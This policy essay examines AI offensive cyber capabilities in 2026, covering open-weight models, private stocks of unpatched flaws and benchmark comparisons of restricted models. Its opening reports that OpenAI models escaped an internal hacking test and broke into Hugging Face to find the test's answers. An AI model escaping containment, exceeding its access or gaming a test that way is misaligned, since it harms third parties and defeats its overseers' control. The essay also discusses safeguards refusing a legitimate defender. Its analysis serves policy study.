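In July 2026, safeguards blocked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, while it was defending itself against a real attack. Between July 9 and 13, OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers, as OpenAI (2026) later disclosed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, its team had to reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, including which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. The team first sent the records to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report,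 while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models. CAISI (2026), a US government center that tests AI models, rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. For this job, a weaker model that would do the work was more useful than a stronger one that refused. Hugging Face also ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

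Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the incident supported "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere." Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, wrote for CEPA, a policy institute, that governments should embrace open models and avoid protectionism against Chinese ones. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

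The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder a legitimate defender when time is short. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the safeguards do, because Hugging Face found another model and stopped the intrusion. It also does not show how many attackers the same safeguards blocked, since attackers have no reason to publish their failed requests. The intruder had not bypassed any restriction on public access, because OpenAI was running its own models and had deliberately reduced their refusals for the test.

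Vetted access might have prevented the problem. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access program only after the attack, and a company that applies beforehand may face fewer refusals when it needs help. Most organizations would find it harder to run an open-weight model. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which are expensive data-center chips. A regional hospital with one or two IT staff is unlikely to have them, so a closed model with fewer refusals would probably help it more than open weights.

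Critics of open weights argue that the lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face would make it just as useful to a criminal. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, gave the model a series of offensive cyber tasks, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

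Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, though Hugging Face adapted within days. His conclusion that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" can apply only to future models, since nobody can recall GLM-5.2. Z.ai has accepted some need for delay. In August it said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

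### American open weights and dependence on China

Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. His case for wide access to closed models does not support releasing open ones, because that case relies on monitoring, which ends once the weights are public. He called GLM-5.2 an emergency because it let attackers work unobserved, and he admits that stronger American open models could help attackers too.

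Saxe thinks dependence on China is the greater danger. Companies increasingly let AI models run commands on their servers. He asks readers to imagine that 80 percent of AI use in liberal democracies relies on models the Chinese government indirectly controls, and compares this to China controlling Windows. If American companies stop publishing competitive weights, organizations that want to run their own model will choose a Chinese one, as Hugging Face did.

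The 80 percent is a thought experiment, and "control" may be too strong a word for a model that users run themselves. Z.ai cannot read Hugging Face's data through a downloaded copy or switch that copy off, but it could have trained the model to misbehave in ways that are hard to detect. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer who publishes as ekr (2026), writes that local models are somewhat safer than hosted ones but may still act maliciously if an untrusted developer trained them. He therefore wants trusted developers to offer both kinds, even though he thinks AI currently favors attackers. So one can share Saxe's worry about China without sharing his optimism about defense.

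The worry justifies some releases better than others. An American model has to be roughly as good and as cheap as GLM-5.2 to replace it, and a model at that level would add little risk. Publishing the weights of a much stronger model would add far more attack capability than competing with the Chinese models requires.

Many supporters of open weights have a commercial interest in them. On July 24, a coalition led by Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership," according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* (2026). Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models, had already argued for openness in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*. Saxe and Baloo work for security companies, which need capable models to build their products. Some supporters say that closed labs have a commercial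 interest in restricting open models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote after the incident that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Depending on American models can also be a risk for other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, warns that price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision could cut a country's defenders off from the best models while its adversaries use them to attack. Open weights would protect such a country against a later export ban, though it would still need the computers and staff to run the model.

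## What happens when only a few hold the knowledge of flaws

Most of the dispute is about who should be able to use a capable model, but a third position concerns the flaws the model has already found. A company that runs such a model on the world's software for a few weeks will have a private collection of unrepaired flaws and working exploits for some of them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that "a private company now has incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project.

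Not everyone who holds this view wants the model released. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie think Anthropic was trying to act responsibly when it held the model back. But they object that a private company alone decides which systems get defended first, and that outsiders have little information to judge its decisions.

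### What a holder can do with a flaw

Suppose an AI company's model finds the missing check in the volunteers' image library from the earlier example, and the company saves the report. Outsiders would learn of some uses of that report more easily than others.

| What the company could do | Who would find out |
|---|---|
| Report the flaw to the volunteers for repair | The volunteers at once, and the public when they announce the fix |
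| Warn a few favored customers | Those customers |
| Attack someone with it | The victim, if it detects the intrusion |
| Sell it | The buyer |
| Lose it to a thief | Possibly nobody, until the thief uses it |

The company might warn only its biggest customers, telling them to turn off image previews while the volunteers write a repair. That protects those customers, but it leaves the hospital exposed and adds people who could leak the secret. Selling knowledge of a flaw can pay very well. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits and resold them to governments, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner.

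Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that the announcement sharply increased the incentive to steal the company's model weights. The saved reports of flaws might tempt a thief even more, because they are much smaller files and already describe flaws that someone with the weights would still need expensive chips and time to find.

### The April 2026 backlog

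By April 7, 2026, Anthropic had found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, and more than 99 percent of the potential flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Part of the delay came before Anthropic told the makers. Carlini and colleagues explain that hired security experts first checked each serious report by hand, so that maintainers would not be overwhelmed with bad ones. This is considerate toward volunteers, but it also means that Anthropic holds reports of flaws that the makers have not yet received.

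The number of flaws known to Anthropic is uncertain. The experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. If the remaining reports were as accurate, Anthropic would have had more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Schneier and Lie point out that Anthropic did not publish how often the model raised false alarms in its unfiltered output, and that rate cannot be worked out from the agreement on severity.

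Other organizations soon had stocks of known flaws too. Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2. The problem is greater when a partner scans open-source code that other people maintain than when it scans its own product, which it can repair itself.

Anthropic could not publish the details of unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so it published 15 cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. The function Anthropic used, SHA-3 with a 224-bit output, has no known shortcut for recovering the file from the string. Preparing two different files with the same hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than anyone can make. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can hash it and check that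 the result matches the string published in April.

A match proves that Anthropic had that exact file when it published the hash. It does not prove that a model found the flaw, that Anthropic told the software's maker promptly, or that nobody else received a copy. Until Anthropic publishes the file, nobody can tell from the hash what it contains, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could be empty. The 15 hashes also provide no check on the thousands of other flaws, and a company that wanted to keep a flaw for itself would not publish a hash for it.

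Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maker. The deadline for a flaw reported on April 7 was August 20. The 135 days had not yet started for flaws still waiting for a human check.

### Who received the model

MeriTalk lists the eleven outside launch partners. All are based in the United States, and all but the Linux Foundation are large companies. Anthropic did not name most of the other organizations with access. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that 12 of about 40 names were public. A hospital therefore often could not tell whether the maker of its software was using the model to look for flaws.

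Fortune (2026) reported that some open-source developers wanted every defender to have the model. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, took no side on the release but found it striking "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors."

Schneier and Lie think it was sensible to give access first to the makers of browsers and operating systems. They worry more about medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. A model has probably seen less of that code in training, so it may miss flaws there unless someone with specialist knowledge guides it. An attacker could supply that knowledge. Schneier and Lie want specialists in medical devices and control systems to have access too, since fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of a whole research community.

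For a time in April, a US agency that exploits flaws had the model while the main civilian agency for getting them fixed did not. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and also protects some American ones, had it by April 19, while its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. CISA, the civilian agency that helps power plants and banks defend themselves, had received a briefing but no access, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get the model. It reportedly gained access later (Developments Today, *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*).

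British intelligence officials said they could use the model through AISI. The European Union waited longer. In May OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own cyber model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would join Glasswing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA began testing about three months later, without the latest version.

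Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, said in The Parliament Magazine's article *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and could weaken Europe's technological sovereignty. He also saw a risk that someone would weaponize the flaws. European governments had reason to be concerned because their hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as American ones, and an American company and an American spy agency could know about a flaw in it before any European authority did.

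In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). The White House cited security and a shortage of computing power. David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

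Five weeks later, Anthropic added about 150 organizations after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others. On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers work with the government to choose who gets such models early. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Anthropic no longer has to decide alone, but a small maintainer or a foreign hospital still has no published standard to appeal to.

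### How governments handle secret flaws

Governments faced this problem long before AI. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows can use it to spy on an adversary, but hospitals in the agency's own country remain vulnerable while it keeps the flaw secret. The United States government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board representing ten departments and agencies. The board considers how many people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence the flaw could provide. Every year, the board reviews each flaw it has kept secret.

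Outsiders know little about the results. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, estimated from interviews, public documents and budget information that the NSA held only dozens of secret flaws (Fortune, 2016). *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023* (Zetter, 2025) describes the government's first public count of the flaws it disclosed, which leaves out how many it kept.

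If Healey was right, Anthropic's stock of software flaws in April 2026 was perhaps a hundred times as large as the NSA's a decade earlier. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the NSA keeps flaws to use them, while Anthropic planned to report the ones it found. But the equities process covers only flaws held by the government, so a company that uses its own model to find a flaw does not have to submit it to the review board.

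The process also cannot prevent theft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a sample of hacking tools linked to the NSA and demanded 1 million bitcoin, then about $580 million, for the key to the rest. Security experts urged the government to warn the makers of the affected products, according to eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?*. In April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. Nakashima and Timberg (2017) reported in the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

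Microsoft had released a patch a month before that publication, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organizations had not installed it. Fifty-nine days after the patch came out, on May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It locked more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

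If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it first found it, hospitals would have had years to install the fix. The NSA got five years of intelligence in exchange for that risk. An AI company that only wants to fix flaws gains nothing comparable by keeping them secret longer than necessary. A theft from such a company could also be harder to contain than the theft from the NSA, because software makers might have to fix thousands of flaws at once.

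### How long a secret flaw stays secret

A secret flaw is most dangerous to the public if someone hostile finds it independently. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw, and their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

Ablon and Bogart, in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. An exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate reports among some 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other open-source software. They estimated that between 15 and 20 percent of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

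The two groups studied different kinds of flaws. Many people hunt for bugs in Chrome and Android, which both offer rewards, so duplicate finds are likely there. The private collection contained flaws that skilled people had chosen because the flaws were exploitable, some in software that fewer people examine. Both estimates may also be too low, because neither method can detect a second finder who keeps quiet, such as a foreign intelligence service.

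Even a low rate of rediscovery matters when there are many unrepaired flaws. The table shows how many of 1,000 such flaws someone else would find, assuming a steady rate through the year.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Found again within 90 days | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 14 | 57 |
| 20% (upper estimate of Herr and colleagues) | 54 | 200 |
| 80% (invented, for widely shared AI tools) | 328 | 800 |

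The rate of rediscovery is probably not constant over time. For Android, Herr and colleagues found that 20 percent of flaws were found again within 90 days, but just over 21 percent within 120. Because most of the duplicates came early, the 90-day column may be too low for software like Android.

AI appears to be raising the rate at which different people find the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, wrote that reports had grown from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in 2026. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the team now saw duplicates daily, "something that never happened before." On the oss-sec mailing list, where open-source developers discuss security, Clemens Lang described independent groups using language models and reporting the same flaw during its embargo.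 Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, concluded that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, similarly wrote in a kernel post quoted by TechYes that if you find a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too."

The larger number of reports could produce many of these duplicates by itself. Suppose the kernel has 10,000 flaws that are equally easy to find, and each report describes one at random. The expected number of matching pairs among *n* reports is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 divided by 10,000. At 130 reports a year, or 2.5 a week, that is about one pair a year. At 2,740 reports a year, or 7.5 a day, it is about 375 pairs a year, or roughly one a day. Tarreau's daily duplicates therefore don't show that different people's models are more likely than chance to find the same flaws, though similar tools would produce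 more duplicates.

Bachmeyer's rule also goes too far for flaws that are hard to find. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system during a search of about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. Someone who asks a public model about OpenBSD once will probably not find it. A flaw like that may stay secret until other people have a comparable model and are willing to pay for a long search.

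If others rediscovered the flaws more often, a private stock of exploits would be less valuable to its owner, because the exploits would stop being exclusive sooner. The public would be no safer while the flaws remained unrepaired. A company with a large stock would have even more reason to report the flaws quickly.

### Ways to limit private stocks

Disclosure deadlines limit how long a company can keep a reported flaw secret. Anthropic plans to shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws in 2027. If others found 80 percent of flaws again within a year, an invented rate, that change would cut the number found again during the embargo from 328 in 1,000 to 124. But if a maker cannot write a repair in 30 days, publishing at the deadline gives attackers the details while every user is still exposed. Deadlines also start only when the maker receives the report, so they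 don't limit how long a flaw can go unreported. A second limit, starting the day the model finds a flaw, would close this gap, but the company would need to hire more people to check reports or send some unchecked.

Wider membership lets more maintainers find flaws in their own software. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. But each new member could also leak its findings. If every member had a 0.1 percent chance per year of having its findings stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about 5 percent with 50 members and 18 percent with 200. Each theft should do less damage, though, if members mostly hold information about flaws in their own products.

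Schneier and Lie propose independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers. An auditor could learn how many flaws a company holds, how long it has held each one, and who has opened the files, none of which the hashes can reveal. The auditor would not need to publish technical details. But an audit cannot rule out secret copies, and it gives one more party access to the stock of flaws.

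The June 2 US executive order told the Treasury to set up a central clearinghouse in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real and help distribute repairs for the most urgent ones. A White House official said closed models, including Mythos, will also search for flaws for it, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The reports go into a database run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC.

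Specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) mostly doubted that the clearinghouse could do all this. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expected people who find flaws to keep reporting them to the software's makers first, and thought the government could help more by telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given that job. CISA says it helps run Gold Eagle, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that CISA was absent from the government's next AI security project in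 October.

Companies may also hesitate to send reports. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending them. The federal law that protects companies when they share such information has lapsed several times, and A&O Shearman notes that the protection depends partly on Congress keeping the law in force.

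Gold Eagle could also recreate the problem of private stocks of flaws within the government. Moussouris called a central collection of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries," who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects. The Department of War, which oversees the NSA, helped set up the clearinghouse, and the White House's announcement contains no rule against an intelligence agency using a reported flaw before the software's maker fixes it.

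## How far the restricted models exceed the available ones

The head-start argument and the worry about private stocks of flaws both depend on restricted models being able to do things that available ones cannot. In April 2026 this was fairly easy to test by comparing Mythos Preview with the public Opus 4.6. The comparison has since become harder because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ mainly in their safeguards. The main tests of the newest models ran with safeguards off or loosened, so they measure how capable the models are, but not how much of that capability is still available to the public.

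### Writing exploits

The starkest comparison is in exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6, which had found the flaws, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

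Both models worked from the same flaws, which the public model had already found, so the test isolates exploit writing. The result is a poorer measure of the danger to Firefox users. Mozilla, which makes the browser, had fixed the flaws in the next version, and the exploits worked only in a JavaScript shell, which runs the engine without the barriers that separate a web page from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a further exploit to cross those barriers. Mythos Preview did cross such barriers in one browser by combining four flaws, but a single success doesn't show how often it would succeed.

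A second Anthropic test covered finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together. Anthropic ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none above. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. The larger difference was at level 5, where Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

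Anthropic ran both tests on its own product. In June, Epoch AI checked the company's claims against public evidence by combining about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

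Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and both models scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, which hides any difference between them.

In the British government's tests, the later version of Mythos Preview did better than the early one. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, the early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as GPT-5.5, and the later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version's lead over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence by itself, because if the two were equally good, the later version would still get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18 percent of the time.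 But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

### Finding flaws

Epoch AI found no clear leap in the ability to find flaws, although the public record seems to show one. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived.

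The organizations may have searched harder. If each flaw costs the same to find, spending 3.62 times as much would produce the 262 percent increase without any improvement in the model. Anthropic was giving Glasswing partners free credits, so a large rise in spending is plausible. The same problem affects the old flaws that Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, during several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for years, but that doesn't show Opus 4.6 would have missed it with the same $10,000. Aisle, Baloo's company, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the showcased flaws, though recognizing a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a whole program.

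Results from curl, a widely used code library, are also evidence against a leap in capability. Many people had audited curl, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that those tools had probably found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Curl may also have had so few flaws left that no tool could have done much better. In either case, an attacker with Mythos Preview would have gained very little against curl. Because curl is unusually well checked, these results are weaker evidence about software that nobody has scanned, such as the medical devices that Schneier and Lie worry about.

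Some partners were more impressed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but this claim covered OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in this area is that fewer of its reports are wrong, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. This saves time for maintainers who read the reports, and would save attackers time too.

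### Later models

The April results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have overtaken Mythos Preview. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, runs CyScenarioBench, a benchmark in which a model must complete a multi-stage attack. The first three results below come from Epoch AI's review and the last two from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Access | Average success rate |
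|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Glasswing partners | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Vetted users | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | General, with safeguards | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted | 59% |

Irregular told Epoch AI in June that results from different developers could be compared. If Irregular has not changed the benchmark since, a generally available model nearly caught up with Mythos Preview within about three months. Safeguards would still have stopped the public from using some of that skill.

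Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 226 tasks on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite. The lower categories are a rough guide to difficulty at best, since Astra solved more of the tasks Irregular had predicted would be hard (39 percent) than of those it had predicted would be medium (30 percent). Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system.

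OpenAI's results show that a benchmark can mislead. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorization may explain some of the drop, but the new flaws could also be harder to exploit, and some might be impossible. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new version, and used two zero-days of its own during the test.

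### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities on a scale whose top level is Critical. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

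On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol was one level lower, at High. In expert-led assessments, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system, using flaws it had found itself.

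Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the experts may have given Astra a better setup or more time. But the disagreement matters because the rating depends on what counts as "hardened". The rating also measures ability in absolute terms, not how much harm a release would add, although the step up from High suggests that Astra could do things OpenAI's earlier models could not.

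### The Zero Energy test

The best outside evidence on the newest models is a test that AISI published on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It is harder than the earlier range, The Last Ones, with stronger security and without the planted way in that The Last Ones had. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organizations on cyber defense.

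The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without help, starting with a connection to the network but no login details. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
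| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI was also struck that the Astra models ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

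The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78 percent (the lower limit at 95 percent confidence). But every run used the same network, so the results are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

A configuration mistake also gave the models an advantage that AISI had not intended, letting them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that this effectively put them in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test therefore shows that they could take over a network from inside, but not that they could break in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the mistake can't explain the difference between the models, since Sol still failed every time.

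Other features of the range made it easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent patches. The network was small, with no cloud services and no employees to trick, so the models had less to search through but also fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access.

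### What a test without defenders can show

Zero Energy had automatic security software but no team watching for alarms. A test like this can show whether a model can find a route through a network and recover from its mistakes, but not whether anyone would have noticed the model in time to stop it.

Active defenders could make a large difference. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and a security team has a 2 percent chance of catching the attacker at each one. The attacker finishes undetected 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the chance of being caught is 5 percent per step, this falls to 8 percent. On a range without defenders, the same attacker would succeed every time. A security team would also have 15 hours to react to a run of median length.

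There is some evidence that the newer models are no better at avoiding detection. On Irregular's short tasks testing this skill, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, even though Astra was much better at almost everything else. So the improvement may be smaller against a company with a good security team than Zero Energy suggests. But a hospital with one or two IT staff has nobody watching the network at night, so Zero Energy's lack of defenders is fairly realistic there.

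AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling." A larger budget, better supporting software or guidance from a skilled person could all help a model do more. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The NCSC responded without such a measurement, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organization.

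### A test that would settle the premise

Testers would need to give every model the same budget to measure how much attack capability a restricted model adds. Thesis9 notes that AISI acknowledged GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. If Sol could do it for $5,000, an invented figure, Astra would add a great deal of capability for a criminal with $500 but very little for an intelligence agency.

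The targets should be networks that none of the models could have seen in training. There should be many of them, because attacking 20 networks once each is more informative than attacking one network 20 times. A security team should defend each network without knowing which model is attacking. AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy and to test breaking in separately from moving around inside, which would provide part of such a test.

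A restricted model should be compared with everything an attacker could use instead: the public version of the same model with its safeguards on, the best older closed model and the best open-weight model. Suppose the restricted version breaks into 12 of 20 networks, the public version into 3, the older closed model into 6 and the open-weight model into 10. The restricted version's advantage over what attackers can already get is two networks, although comparing it only with the public version would suggest nine. With only 20 networks, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

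## Whether faster discovery of flaws favors repair or attack

Suppose a restricted model is much better at finding flaws than anything attackers can get. Releasing it would help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and it isn't obvious which side would gain more. Attackers need flaws that defenders have not yet repaired, so the answer depends on how many flaws there are, how quickly each side finds them, and how many new ones programmers add.

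### When the supply of flaws runs out

Years before language models could find flaws on their own, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. They argue that the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*. If each side's finds are independent of the other's, the expected number of flaws that only attackers know about is

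*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this number rises and then falls:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

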